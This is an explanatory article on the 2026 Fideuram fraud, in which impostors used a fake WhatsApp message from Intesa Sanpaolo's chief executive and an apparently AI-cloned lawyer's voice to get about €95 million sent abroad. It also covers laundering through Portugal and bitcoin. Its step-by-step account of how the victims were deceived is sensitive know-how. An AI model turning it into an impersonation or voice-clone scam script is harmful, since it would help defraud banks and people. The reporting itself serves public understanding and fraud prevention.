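# The €95 million voice-clone and WhatsApp fraud at Fideuram, Intesa Sanpaolo's private bank

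## What happened at Fideuram in February 2026?

Fideuram, which manages the savings and investments of wealthy clients, is the private bank of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest banking group. In February 2026 it sent about €95 million to accounts abroad because its chairman believed a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help. Fraudsters had written the message, and they followed it with a phone call from someone who sounded like a lawyer the chairman knew. By most accounts they had copied the lawyer's voice with AI. Banks and prosecutors in several countries later recovered or froze more than half of the money. The case became public on 25 September 2026, when Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reported that about €36 million was still missing.

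### The bank and the money

The money came from Fideuram, as the first sentence of the Reuters story makes clear, but that story's headline names Intesa as the loser. TechRadar's headline, *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam* (Fadilpašić, 2026), also refers to Intesa and doesn't mention Fideuram. The fraudsters used only the name of Intesa's chief executive. The headlines have some basis, since a parent company includes a subsidiary's losses in its group accounts. But they obscure the fact that the two companies are separate enough for one to ask the other for a favour. This matters because the false request was for such a favour. According to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), Intesa supposedly wanted to seize a financial opportunity abroad and, for technical reasons, needed the payments to pass through Fideuram's treasury.

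A bank's treasury is the department that manages the bank's own money, rather than its clients' money. It keeps enough cash on hand to meet the day's obligations and routinely sends and receives large sums, so a request to the treasury for tens of millions of euros is less strange than it sounds to an outsider.

The money was probably the bank's own, though no source quite settles it. Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026) describes a request to move funds out of Fideuram's treasury, and Avico's *Truffa da 36 milioni all'ex presidente di Fideuram* (2026) describes some €95 million leaving the bank's coffers. Both phrases suggest the bank's own funds, but neither comes from someone who has seen the accounts, and newspapers use "coffers" loosely. Reuters and il Giornale mention no client who lost money, which is consistent with this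 reading. Cash in an ordinary bank account legally belongs to the bank, which owes the client an equal sum, so even if some of the €95 million had started out as deposits, the loss would fall first on Fideuram.

Fideuram leads the Italian private-banking market and manages about €450 billion, according to Forbes Italia. This is its clients' wealth, and the bank's treasury could not touch most of it. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) cites the figure to show that a request for close to €100 million was well within the bank's reach. That may be true, but the €450 billion is poor evidence for it. The comparison also makes the loss look smaller than it was, because €95 million is only about 0.02% of that total. The cash that the treasury could send abroad on a given day, or the bank's yearly profit, would be a better yardstick.

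### The people

Paolo Molesini was Fideuram's chairman at the time. Some English accounts call him its president, a literal translation of the Italian *presidente*, which here means the person who chairs the board. The chief executive, or *amministratore delegato*, normally handles an Italian company's day-to-day management. Carlo Messina holds that post at Intesa Sanpaolo, the parent company, and his name appeared on the WhatsApp message. A chairman of Fideuram would have had good reason to take a request from him seriously.

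The phone call seemed to come from the managing partner in Italy of A&O Shearman, a large international law firm. Molesini knew the real managing partner, who had no part in the affair and, by il Giornale's account, no knowledge of it. The fraudsters presented him as the go-between for the supposed deal.

Molesini passed the request to Fideuram's head of finance and treasury, who had the payments made. The Italian papers mostly call this executive the finance director. Reuters' sources said prosecutors were not investigating Molesini or any other Fideuram executive.

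### The type of fraud

Il Post classes the case as a CEO fraud, in which someone poses as a senior executive to make staff send money. The usual target is an employee who hesitates to question an order from the top. This case is unusual because Molesini was a senior figure himself, but Messina ran the parent company, so Molesini faced similar pressure not to question the order.

CEO fraud is a form of social engineering, which means getting past security by manipulating people instead of breaking into systems. Il Giornale points out that nobody had to break into a computer at Fideuram. The people with the authority to send the money sent it through the bank's own procedures. Such frauds are hard to stop with the tools banks use against hackers, because every login and payment instruction is genuine.

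Two kinds of forgery made the story more believable. Molesini received emails that seemed to come from the law firm, with details of the companies and accounts to pay. Disguising the origin of a message, call or email so that it seems to come from someone else is called spoofing. If AI produced the lawyer's voice, it was a voice clone, which is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. Voice clones are a type of deepfake, a term for audio, images or video made or altered by AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not.

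A fraudster doesn't need AI or much technical skill to spoof a WhatsApp message. It takes a few minutes to open an account on a new number and add another person's name and photograph. The reports attribute the voice on the phone to AI, but not the WhatsApp message, so stories describing an "AI messaging scam" conflate the two.

### From February to September

The most exact dates come from a Court of Milan seizure decree, which froze part of the money. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) summarises the decree's reconstruction of the fraud. By this account, Molesini received the first WhatsApp message on 23 February, and the first payment left the same day. Six more payments followed on 24 February and four on 25 February. That day, a Portuguese bank that had received some of the money warned Fideuram that the payments looked suspicious. Reuters and il Giornale instead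 report that Fideuram noticed the problem itself. Both versions may be partly true if the Portuguese warning set off the internal checks.

Forbes Italia reports that all of this happened within "a few hours", which is almost certainly wrong. According to Williams, the decree gives the day of each batch of payments, and La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* also dates the fraud to 23–25 February. Someone might have phoned Messina during the two nights in that period, so it is harder to see why nobody stopped to check than if everything had happened in an afternoon.

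On 12 March, about two weeks after the last payment, Molesini resigned as chairman. The official announcement gave personal reasons, and Reuters notes that Fideuram did not elaborate at the time. Meanwhile, Milan prosecutors had opened a case in response to a criminal complaint. In May the authorities carried out the seizure decree, which froze €13 million at a bank in Portugal, according to Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026). The decree also named a foreign suspect.

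The wider public learned of the fraud only on 25 September, seven months to the day after the last of the payments.

### How the story came out

The Milan newspaper Corriere della Sera broke the story in its print edition that morning, a Friday. Other Italian outlets had summaries online within hours. Il Giornale, Sky TG24, Forbes Italia, Avico and Il Post all credit Corriere for the facts, so their agreement on the WhatsApp message, the cloned voice and the €36 million is not independent confirmation.

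The Italian versions are also more cautious than they look in translation. Italian journalists use the conditional for claims they have not established themselves, and Il Post uses it for the central events. Molesini *avrebbe ricevuto* ("is said to have received") the message, and the fraudsters *avrebbero riprodotto* ("are said to have reproduced") the voice. English has no equally compact way to mark this, so the caution is easily lost in English retellings.

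Reuters published a story on the same day. It credits Corriere with the first report but rests on two unnamed people "familiar with the matter", which makes it the main first-hand account in English. It added that authorities in China, Portugal and Italy had together recovered about €53 million, and that Milan prosecutors were investigating a foreign national living outside Europe. Intesa Sanpaolo and Fideuram declined to comment. It is hard to judge how far Reuters confirms Corriere's report, because the same people may have talked to both.

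The decree, issued by a judge, gives specific transfers, dates and account holders, while the newspapers give round numbers. Its reconstruction is provisional, because Italian courts make such orders before any trial, based largely on what prosecutors have found so far. The fullest English account of the decree, Williams' article of 30 September on the English-language website The Vermilion, reads like a translation from Italian. It describes some €39.5 million as "missing from the appeal", a word-for-word rendering of *mancare all'appello*, an Italian idiom for being unaccounted for.

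Williams's article can be relied on, with some care, for the dates and the order of events. La Stampa, a national newspaper, gives the same three days and the same loss of €39.5 million, which suggests that Williams conveys the decree accurately on those points. The match does not show that the decree is right, because La Stampa may well have drawn on the same document. Where Williams is the only source, as with some of the steps in the deception, the details are best read as what the investigators reportedly believe.

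By the following week technology sites had picked up the story. TechSpot's *Scammers used an AI voice clone and a fake WhatsApp message*, published on 28 September, links to Reuters and repeats what Reuters' sources said. It has no sources of its own, but it makes two claims that Reuters' reporting does not support. The first is that an executive "lost his high-paying position" because of the scam. Reuters reported a resignation for personal reasons and did not link it to the scam. The second is that there were no humans behind the phone call. Reuters' sources had said only that the callers used AI to replicate the lawyer's voice, so a person could still have been speaking or typing at the other end.

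Fadilpašić's story for TechRadar followed on 29 September, under a headline that put the scam's cost to Italy's top bank at "nearly €100 million". This is most likely a rounding of the eleven payments, which came to €95.18 million according to the decree as Williams reports it. Williams' headline also rounds the total up to €100 million, and Il Post had written that the sum requested was close to €100 million. "Nearly €100 million" is acceptable for what Fideuram sent but far too high for what the fraud cost, because the bank got a large part of the money back. Avico's headline puts the fraud at €36 million, which is the sum still missing, not the sum the fraudsters obtained.

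## How were the chairman and the head of treasury deceived?

The fraudsters wrote separately to Fideuram's chairman and its head of finance and treasury, and used each man to make the other believe the story. Most newspapers report only how the chairman was deceived. The account of how the head of treasury was deceived comes from the decree, chiefly through Williams's article, which is a translation from Italian. Italian papers confirm that the decree exists. Judge Sonia Mancini signed it in May, according to il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026). *Una telefonata dall’ad di Intesa* (2026), on the aggregator Zazoom, reproduces the opening of Il Fatto Quotidiano's *Voce falsa dell'AD di Intesa con l'IA* (2026), which describes a five-page document setting out the whole affair. Williams is still the only source for several steps in the sequence.

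### The message from "Messina"

On 23 February Molesini received a WhatsApp message from someone claiming to be Carlo Messina. Williams reports that it came from a different number from the one Molesini had for Messina. WhatsApp shows a number instead of a saved name when the sender isn't in the phone's contacts, so Molesini probably had a warning sign on his screen from the start. The newspapers that retold Corriere's story don't mention that the number was different, which makes the deception look more convincing than it was.

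According to Williams, the familiar tone of the message and the references in it persuaded him all the same, though Williams gives no examples. In Italian, a single word can make a message sound familiar, because a writer has to choose between the informal *tu* and the formal *lei*, and a stranger would not normally use *tu* with the chairman of a bank. Molesini may also have excused the number because executives change phones or keep two, and one who is working on a secret deal has a reason to avoid his usual line. This is a guess, since no report mentions any explanation for the number.

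Il Fatto Quotidiano reports that the cloned voice was Messina's. According to the opening of its article, which Zazoom reproduces, the fraud began with a WhatsApp call in a voice that seemed real even in its way of expressing itself. The reporter seems to have read the decree, so this account is hard to dismiss. But Reuters' two sources and the outlets that relay Corriere say the cloned voice was the lawyer's and that Messina was impersonated only in a written message. The fraudsters may have imitated both men's voices. Or a journalist may have mistaken a passage in the decree about Messina's familiar tone, which Williams applies to the messages, for a description of a voice. The version with the lawyer's voice has more support, though much of it goes back to Corriere.

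The accounts also differ on what the false Messina wanted. In Corriere's version, he wanted money for the foreign deal that Intesa could not pay for directly. Il Giornale cites "technical reasons", Avico "practical reasons" and Il Post "technical problems", which look like three paraphrases of one passage. In Williams's summary of the decree, the story was that Intesa was urgently buying an international bank, and the money had to go through Fideuram because a leak would ruin the purchase.

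The two versions are compatible, since the fraudsters could have given both reasons, but the need for secrecy is a much better lie. A technical problem might have led Molesini to ask what sort of fault could stop Italy's largest bank from making a transfer, and who was fixing it. The need for secrecy discourages such questions and also explains why the request came to Fideuram, why it came by private message and why Molesini should not discuss it with anyone.

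Real takeovers also require secrecy. A listed company has to keep a planned purchase confidential because the news would move share prices, and the law limits who may know beforehand. An experienced banker would therefore find a request for silence ordinary. The demand for money the same day is harder to accept, because anyone who wants to take over a bank in the European Union first needs approval from its supervisors, which normally takes months. A buyer might owe a deposit or a fee before then, but none of the reports explains what the payments were supposed to be for.

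### The lawyer and the paperwork

Next came the false lawyer. Reuters has him telephoning to confirm the instruction, and il Giornale adds that Molesini recognised the timbre of the real lawyer's voice. Williams writes only that a man "contacted" Molesini under the lawyer's name, and mentions neither a phone call nor AI at this step. (Whether the voice was in fact a clone is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

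A lawyer was a good choice for the second role because companies hire outside lawyers to handle takeovers, so Molesini could expect one to call, ask for signatures and send account details. The call also made the story more believable. Anyone can write from an unknown number, but Molesini had now heard the same thing in a voice he knew, supposedly from a respected firm outside the bank.

According to Williams's account of the decree, three kinds of document followed. The first was a confidentiality agreement, which the false lawyer asked Molesini to sign. Such agreements are routine in takeovers, but this one was also useful to the fraudsters because anyone who signed it could not ask a colleague for advice without breaking a written promise. Williams does not report whether Molesini signed it.

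The second document was a power of attorney, in which one party authorises another to act on its behalf. It seemed to be signed by Intesa's top management. Williams doesn't specify whom it authorised to do what, but it most likely let the lawyer act for Intesa. If so, it would have dealt with the obvious objection that a law firm has no business telling a bank where to send its money. But the document was valid only if the signatures were genuine, and a recipient can't tell from a scanned signature who put it there.

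Eleven payment instructions on the firm's headed paper came last, matching the eleven transfers that Fideuram then made. Il Giornale and Il Post mention only the spoofed emails with the account details, not an agreement or power of attorney. Those emails probably carried the documents that the decree lists, though no report makes the connection.

The paperwork made a favour between executives look like a procedure. A treasury can do little with a WhatsApp message, but it can process a payment instruction that gives a beneficiary, an account number and an amount. The paperwork took no special skill to produce, since anyone can copy a letterhead from a genuine letter.

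The first payment, of €4.98 million, left on the day of the first message, so Fideuram must have received at least one instruction within hours. The reports don't make clear whether the other ten instructions came with it or arrived over the next two days.

### The message to the head of treasury

Molesini could ask for the payments, but he needed someone else to make them. In the versions that follow Corriere, the head of treasury simply carries out the chairman's request. Williams adds that the fraudsters had also sent the head of treasury a WhatsApp message. Posing as a chief executive, they told him that Molesini would be in touch to arrange urgent and confidential transfers. Molesini then contacted him with that request, which Williams calls the decisive confirmation.

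It is not certain whose name the fraudsters used with the head of treasury, but Fideuram's own chief executive is a better guess than Messina. Williams writes that the sender posed as "the CEO of the company" right after describing the recipient as head of finance and treasury at Fideuram, so "the company" most naturally means Fideuram. Williams also calls this impostor "the false Ad", from the Italian abbreviation for *amministratore delegato* (chief executive), but calls the one who wrote to Molesini "the false Messina". A writer who meant Messina both times would have had little reason to change the label. This is still only a guess, because the text is a translation and "the company" could stand for an Italian word that meant the whole group.

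The answer affects how the trick worked. A chairman does not usually order payments, so an instruction from Molesini alone might have puzzled the head of treasury. A message from Fideuram's chief executive would have prevented that confusion, and would also mean that the fraudsters used a third real person's name, along with Messina's and the lawyer's. If they wrote as Messina instead, they were relying on his rank in the parent company, as they had with Molesini.

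This part of the story also affects how one judges the head of treasury. According to Corriere, as relayed by other outlets, he moved €95 million because the chairman told him to. According to the decree, someone he took to be a chief executive had already told him about the transfers, and the chairman's request matched what he had heard.

### Why the confirmations proved so little

By the time the money moved, the deal seemed to have the backing of Messina and a senior lawyer, of Intesa's top management on paper, of a chief executive in another message, and of Molesini himself. The same fraudsters had faked all of this backing except Molesini's, and he believed in the deal only because of the rest.

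Suppose, to use invented numbers, Molesini assumed that a real deal would always lead to a call from the lawyer, and that an impostor could fake such a call only one time in ten. The call should then multiply his odds that the deal was real by ten. Equally convincing documents from a wholly separate source would multiply them by ten again, making a hundred in all. But fraudsters who can fake the call will almost always have forged documents ready too, so documents that follow the call are about as likely in a fraud as in a real deal and should hardly change his mind. Molesini seems to have counted them anyway, since Williams writes that they strengthened his belief in the operation.

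The head of treasury was in a harder position because one of his two sources was genuine. The request came from the real Molesini, who made it in good faith. The sender of the earlier message had also correctly predicted the request, which is usually a good sign that someone knows what is going on. The fraudsters could predict it because they had told Molesini what to ask for.

An ordinary conversation between the two men might have made things worse. If the head of treasury had asked whether the deal was real, Molesini would have vouched for it in good faith. If Molesini had had doubts, he could have been reassured to learn that a chief executive had written to the head of treasury too. To uncover the fraud themselves, they would have needed to compare how each had been contacted, and perhaps notice that both messages had come by WhatsApp. If the second message also came from an unfamiliar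 number, which no report mentions either way, two unfamiliar numbers in one day would have been hard to explain. Otherwise, only an outsider such as the real Messina or the real lawyer could have ended the deception. A later section covers the checks that would have brought one of them in.

Il Giornale stresses that the fraudsters convincingly staged contact by WhatsApp, telephone and email. A person who gets the same story through three channels tends to feel that he has checked it. As far as the reports show, Molesini had not checked it, because every contact came from the fraudsters rather than from someone he had chosen to ask.

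### Authority, urgency, secrecy and familiarity

Forbes Italia says the fraud was built around the group's chain of command, and that nobody in Piazza San Carlo, the Turin square where Intesa has its head office, argues with Messina's name. Experiments have shown that people will obey a caller who claims authority. In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966), by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues, a man telephoned 22 hospital nurses and said he was a doctor. None of them had met him. He told them to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on the label of an unfamiliar drug, and 21 started to do so before the researchers stopped them.

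Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson got a very different result in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders* (1977). They used a drug that the nurses knew well and let them talk to colleagues, and only two of 18 nurses were ready to obey. Because the study changed both conditions at once, it can't show how much of the difference came from being able to ask someone. A bank chairman in 2026 is also in very different circumstances from a ward nurse in the 1960s. Still, the comparison suggests that people are most likely to obey authority when they face an unfamiliar request alone, and a story about a secret takeover puts the victim in that position.

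Urgency gets more attention in advice about fraud. Banco Desio, an Italian bank, tells customers first of all to stay calm and resist haste in *Business E-mail Compromise (BEC)*, its leaflet on payment fraud by email, because fraudsters create pressure to make people react without thinking. *Understanding Scam Victims* (2011), Frank Stajano and Paul Wilson's study of confidence tricks staged for a British television series, similarly argues that people under time pressure switch to a way of deciding that involves less reasoning. The study relies on a collection of cases, not a controlled experiment, but its argument fits the first day at Fideuram well.

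Ten of the eleven payments went out on the second and third days, and secrecy explains those better than panic does. Panic has usually passed by the next day, but Molesini could think about the deal for as long as he liked and still feel unable to mention it to anyone who might have seen through it.

By the second day, the first payment had also gone out, so doubting the deal meant doubting what he had already done. By Williams's account, the payments grew each day, from a single payment of just under €5 million on the first to an average of about €7.9 million on the second and about €10.6 million on the third. The fraudsters may have started small on purpose, because people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. They may equally have been working around limits on the receiving accounts.

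Familiarity probably influenced Molesini the most, and it is the hardest of the four to guard against. A bank can tell staff to distrust urgent or secret requests more easily than it can tell a chairman to distrust a colleague's manner or an acquaintance's voice, because he relies on both every day. Familiarity also helped the fraudsters get past the one visible flaw, the wrong number. Molesini apparently gave more weight to the message's tone, which sounded like Messina, although the number was better evidence. A stranger can imitate a tone, but would have needed control of Messina's account or phone to send a message from his saved number.

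### What the fraudsters had to know in advance

According to Williams, the fraudsters "knew who to involve and how to reach them". The explanation below of how they knew is mostly inferred from the sequence of events.

Much of this information was public. Messina runs a listed company, and law firms name their managing partners on their websites. Molesini was well known in Italian finance. Forbes Italia identifies him in a photo caption as president of Assoreti, the association of Italian firms that sell investments through financial advisers. A 2004 agency photograph reprinted in il Giornale shows him presenting a new private bank as head of private banking at Banca Intesa. Banca Intesa was one of the two groups that later merged into Intesa Sanpaolo, so an outsider could easily have worked out that he and Messina had known each other for years, and that a friendly tone would suit a message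 between them.

Other information was harder to find. The fraudsters had mobile numbers for both Molesini and the head of treasury. They knew, or guessed, that Molesini had met the lawyer, since there is little point in copying a voice the victim has never heard. A guess would have been reasonable, because the chairman of a large bank in Milan has probably met the heads of the city's big law firms. They also needed some idea of how Messina wrote. How much they needed to know depends on what the "references" in the message were, and Williams's wording could describe anything from a remark about the group's results to something only the two men knew.

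The fraudsters understood that the chairman's word would carry weight with the treasury, that they needed to prepare the head of treasury, and that the message to him should come first. Someone with inside knowledge could have told them this, though none of the reports mentions a suspected insider. A company's website and a professional networking profile often reveal who runs its treasury, and anyone who has worked in a large company could guess the rest. Another possibility is that the fraudsters got help from other criminals. Williams says that criminals in general trade such data and tools among themselves, partly on the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach only with special software, but cites no evidence that these fraudsters bought anything there.

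## Where did the money go, and how much came back?

Fideuram sent just over half of the money to Portuguese companies and the rest to a company with a bank account in Hong Kong. All of the Hong Kong money came back. About a quarter of the Portuguese money is in a blocked account, and the rest, about €39.5 million, is missing. These figures come from the decree as Williams reports it. They differ from the figures in most newspapers, but they are consistent with one another.

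### The eleven transfers

| Date (2026) | Transfers | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | 1 | A Portuguese company's account at Banco BPI | €4.98 million |
| 24 February | 6 | Other Portuguese companies | €47.635 million |
| 25 February | 4 | One company's account at Bank of China in Hong Kong | €42.565 million |
| Total | 11 | | €95.18 million |

Williams gives no amount for 24 February, so the table's figure for that day is the total minus the amounts for the other two days.

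The Portuguese companies received about €52.6 million, or 55% of the total. But Reuters' sources said the transfers went mainly to China and Hong Kong, and il Giornale and Sky TG24, both relaying Corriere, say the same. If the decree's amounts are right, Portugal received more than Hong Kong, and none of the eleven payments went to mainland China. The mention of China may come from the name of Bank of China, a state-owned, Beijing-based bank with a large business in Hong Kong. Hong Kong may also have stood out because a single company there received over €42 million, while several companies shared the Portuguese money.

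The Portuguese total is a little less certain than the table suggests, because Williams names a bank only for the first payment, and a Portuguese company can hold an account in another country. But Banco BPI still had €13.1 million when the money was blocked, and it had received only €4.98 million on the first day. Unless some of the blocked money came from elsewhere, at least €8.1 million of the second day's payments must also have gone to BPI. *Uma mensagem de WhatsApp, uma voz clonada e 95 milhões de euros* (Laranjeira, 2026), an article in the Portuguese business press, also reports that the fraud passed through Portugal.

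Criminals have used Portuguese accounts in this way before. Observador's *MP acusa pessoa e empresa por branqueamento e falsificação* (2026) describes a separate case in which prosecutors charged a person and a company with money laundering and forgery. The proceeds of a CEO fraud run from abroad had arrived in a Portuguese bank account used to disguise them on their way to China. Such an account is useful because a payment from Italy to another euro country attracts less attention than one to Asia. This may be why the fraudsters left the Hong Kong transfers until last.

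### Who raised the alarm?

Williams identifies the Portuguese bank that warned Fideuram on 25 February as Banco BPI. Fideuram's internal checks then exposed the fraud. Il Giornale and Reuters do not mention the warning. Reuters' sources said Fideuram quickly detected the irregularities and alerted banks and authorities in several countries.

The version with BPI is more convincing because it names a bank and a date and comes from a judge's order. Reuters' sources have a reason to give Fideuram the credit if they are close to the bank.

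In a CEO fraud, the receiving bank is often better placed to notice the fraud than the sending bank. Fideuram saw payments that its own head of treasury had ordered. BPI could see who owned the receiving account, how much money normally passed through it, and whether the owner was trying to send the new money straight out again. Anti-money-laundering rules require banks to look into activity that doesn't match what they know about a customer, and few companies receive €5 million from a foreign private bank without warning.

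"Quickly" also overstates how fast Fideuram reacted. The warning from Portugal came two days after the first payment, when at least seven of the eleven transfers had gone. No report gives the hour, so the four Hong Kong payments may have left before or after it. If any left afterwards, Fideuram reacted more slowly than anyone has reported. More likely, they had already gone and the warning came in time for Fideuram to get them back. In that case, the warning helped the bank recover much of the €42.565 million.

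### How a recall and a freeze work

To recover a payment that has reached another bank, the sending bank has to issue a recall, a request that the receiving bank return the money. If the receiving bank hasn't yet credited its customer's account, it can usually return the payment easily. Once it has, it may need the customer's consent or a legal ground to remove the money, and a fraudster will not consent. If the customer has already moved the money on, there is nothing left to return, and the receiving bank does not normally have to cover the loss.

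A freeze applies to money that is still in the account but that the bank can't simply send back. It stops the account holder from withdrawing anything while the authorities work out whose money it is. A bank can usually hold a suspicious payment briefly while it reports it, but a longer hold requires an order from an authority, and eventually, in most cases, from a court.

Both stages seem to have happened in Portugal. Williams writes that the €13.1 million was "administratively blocked", which suggests a measure that didn't need a judge. According to il Giornale, Milan prosecutors then worked with colleagues in Lisbon through Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors in different member states cooperate, and Judge Mancini ordered the money seized. The authorities carried out her decree only in May, so the first block presumably held the money for more than two months.

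The Hong Kong money was simpler to recover. Il Giornale reports that Fideuram used interbank cooperation channels, and that a bank in China blocked more than €40 million and sent it back. The bank was almost certainly Bank of China in Hong Kong, since the amount matches. As far as the reports show, Fideuram did not have to wait for a court there.

The Hong Kong payments left on the day of the alarm, and all of the money came back. The Portuguese companies had received theirs one or two days earlier, and three quarters of it had gone. This suggests that hours matter, although the banks and countries were different too. The time difference may also have helped in Hong Kong, which is seven hours ahead of Italy in February. A payment that left Milan at noon would have arrived at seven in the evening, when most of the people who could have moved it on for the fraudsters had gone home. That is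 a guess, since no report gives the times of the payments.

Within the euro area the fraudsters faced no such delay. Since October 2025 banks there have had to let customers send instant payments, which arrive within ten seconds at any hour. Recalling a payment can take far longer, because the rules for ordinary euro transfers give the receiving bank 15 working days to answer. Banks can act much faster if they choose to, but even the fastest will be too late if the fraudster empties the account on the first afternoon.

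Prosecutors face the same problem. On the morning the Fideuram case became public, Pedro Verdelho, head of the cybercrime office of Portugal's Prosecutor General, described recovering scam money as a race against time, made harder when the money crosses a border (Laranjeira, 2026).

### How much is still missing?

According to the decree, Fideuram sent €95.18 million and got €42.565 million back. Another €13.1 million is blocked at BPI, so about €39.5 million is missing.

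Reuters' sources said roughly €53 million had been recovered and some €36 million was missing. That makes €89 million, about €6 million less than the €95 million in the same story. Rounding probably explains part of the gap. Zazoom's *Truffa Fideuram indagato un 48enne israeliano* (2026) reproduces the opening of a Corriere article of 26 September, which says investigators and the bank had mainly recovered two sums, of €40 million and €13 million. These add up to Reuters' €53 million, but the exact amounts total €55.7 million, which narrows the gap by €2.7 million.

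The other €3.5 million is the difference between the €39.5 million missing in the decree and the €36 million missing in the newspapers. The two may not conflict, because il Giornale and Sky TG24 both say that *at least* €36 million is missing, though other outlets omit "at least".

A third version, in Zazoom's *Truffa da 95mln di € a Fideuram tramite finto Whatsapp Ai* (2026), gives €59 million recovered and €36 million missing. The €59 million is probably just the €95 million total minus the missing €36 million. No report identifies recoveries that add up to €59 million.

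Fideuram's own accounts provide a separate check. Zazoom's *Truffato l'ex presidente di Fideuram Spillati 95 milioni con IA e Whatsapp* (2026) reproduces the opening of an article in the newspaper La Verità, which found a €38 million charge in the bank's report for the first half of 2026. The charge appears under costs unrelated to ordinary business, which were zero a year earlier. The passages that La Verità quotes don't mention the February fraud by name, though one refers to growing operational risks from fraud. Still, the size and timing of the charge make it very likely that it came from the February fraud.

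The €38 million charge in the accounts may not equal the missing sum exactly, since the bank may have allowed for money it expected to recover. But it is closer to the decree's figure than to the newspapers', and it doesn't depend on what anyone told a reporter. ANSA's headline also gave €39.5 million, although the news agency may have taken that number from the decree.

On this evidence, €39.5 million is the better figure, at least for May. Small recoveries may have reduced the sum since then, which would fit the decree's €39.5 million in May, the bank's €38 million at the end of June and Corriere's €36 million in September. But no report mentions any recoveries, and the three sources may have counted different things.

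The accounts also suggest that Fideuram expected to get back the €13.1 million at BPI. If it had expected to lose that money as well, it would have needed a charge of nearly €53 million. Reuters' sources counted the money as recovered, but Williams calls it blocked, Sky TG24 calls it frozen and il Giornale says it is under seizure, and none of these three says that anyone has returned it.

Returning the frozen €13.1 million to Fideuram takes a further decision. Under a 2018 EU regulation, a country that has frozen money for another member state can hand it to the victim before any trial ends, but only if nobody contests the victim's ownership and the authorities don't need the money as evidence. The Portuguese companies, or other people whose money passed through the same accounts, could object. Until Fideuram receives the frozen money, only €42.565 million, or 45% of what it sent, has certainly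 come back. The widespread claim that the bank recovered more than half is true only if the total includes the frozen money.

### The route of the missing money

Since the Hong Kong payments came back in full, all of the missing money must have left through the Portuguese companies. The most detailed account of what happened next, in the opening of the Corriere article on Zazoom, describes money passing through accounts in Malta, then through Luxembourg and the Netherlands, then through a Canadian money-transfer platform, and finally into two bitcoin wallets that investigators connect to their suspect.

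Corriere describes this route for only about €4 million, a tenth of the missing sum. The rest may have followed a similar route, or the fraudsters may have split it among many different ones. Zazoom's shorter *Frode da 95 milioni a Fideuram indagato un 48enne israeliano* (2026) mentions only Malta and the Netherlands, and its headline gives the impression that the whole €95 million went that way before becoming bitcoin.

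Even the €4 million is in some doubt. Williams writes that the investigators traced at least 4,260 dollars to the suspect, roughly a thousand times less. The larger sum could have passed through the wallets, with only the smaller one reaching the suspect. But somebody may also have misread one figure as the other, since both figures start with 4 and Italian uses a full stop where English uses a comma in large numbers.

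Moving money through several countries is a standard laundering technique called layering. Each transfer looks like an ordinary payment, and investigators need the records of one account to find the next. This is slow but manageable inside the EU, where member states, including Malta, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, have to carry out each other's freezing orders. But an order is of little use if the money left the account weeks before prosecutors heard of it.

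Canada is outside that system. In Canada and any other country outside the EU, the Milan prosecutors depend on letters rogatory, which are formal requests for help from one country's judicial authorities to another's. Il Giornale and Sky TG24 report that the investigators have sent such requests to several countries. An answer can take months, and a country that receives a request may have to ask another country for help in turn.

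### Why bitcoin makes recovery harder

Bitcoin is a digital currency that no bank or government runs. A network of computers around the world keeps a shared public record, called the blockchain, of every payment. A bitcoin wallet is a program or device that stores secret codes, called keys, and whoever has the keys can spend the coins.

A recall doesn't work for bitcoin because there is no receiving bank to send it to. Nobody can reverse a bitcoin payment once the network has confirmed it, or freeze coins in a private wallet the way BPI blocked an account. Opening a wallet doesn't require a name or a passport. A thief can also split the coins among thousands of wallets, exchange them for other cryptocurrencies, or send them through a mixer, a service that pools many people's coins to hide which belong to whom.

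But the public record is permanent, which makes bitcoin easier to follow than bank money in one respect. Investigators have to ask Malta for records of payments from a Maltese account, while anyone with an internet connection can see every payment ever made from a bitcoin wallet. The record doesn't show who owns the wallet, but the owner often reveals that later by using a business that keeps customer records. In the EU and many other places, exchanges, the companies that trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money, have to identify their customers, and they can freeze what a customer holds with them. The Milan investigators apparently found their suspect's name by following converted money in this way.

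The authorities need either an exchange's cooperation or the keys to take the coins back. In 2022 the US Department of Justice seized more than 94,000 bitcoin, then worth about $3.6 billion, that a hacker had stolen from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016. Investigators had followed the coins for years but could seize them only after finding the keys in a file that one of the suspects kept online.

Italian and Portuguese police have seized cryptocurrency together on a much smaller scale. According to Italy's Polizia di Stato, Milan prosecutors coordinated an operation called "Trust" with help from Portugal's Polícia Judiciária and Europol, the EU's police agency. It began with a complaint from two young Milan entrepreneurs and led to one arrest, 12 searches and the seizure of several hundred thousand euros in cryptocurrency. The case has no known link to Fideuram, and the sum is about a hundredth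 of what the bank is missing, but it shows that the same prosecutors' office has seized criminals' cryptocurrency before.

Reuters' sources said that nobody has traced the missing funds since they were converted into cryptocurrency. According to il Giornale, the investigators hope to reach the funds before the fraudsters turn them into cash. The fraudsters run the greatest risk of exposure when they cash out, because €39.5 million in bitcoin is hard to spend directly and hard to sell without an exchange. If they find an exchange that doesn't ask for names, or one in a country that ignores requests from Milan, the investigators may be able to watch the coins arrive there and still recover nothing.

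## Who is under investigation, and were other Italian banks hit?

By late September 2026, Milan prosecutors had identified one suspect in the Fideuram case, a 48-year-old Israeli man. They thought he had worked with others they had not yet identified. The reported evidence against him is a cryptocurrency trail, and press accounts differ on whether he received thousands or millions of euros. The same office was also investigating frauds worth about €26 million at two other banks, reportedly Banca Ifis and a small cooperative bank, but had not linked the three cases.

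### The prosecutors and the judge

All three investigations began with complaints from the banks, according to il Giornale. Italian prosecutors can pursue the basic form of fraud only if the victim files a complaint. A bank might keep quiet to avoid embarrassment, but it would then struggle to get a court to freeze the money.

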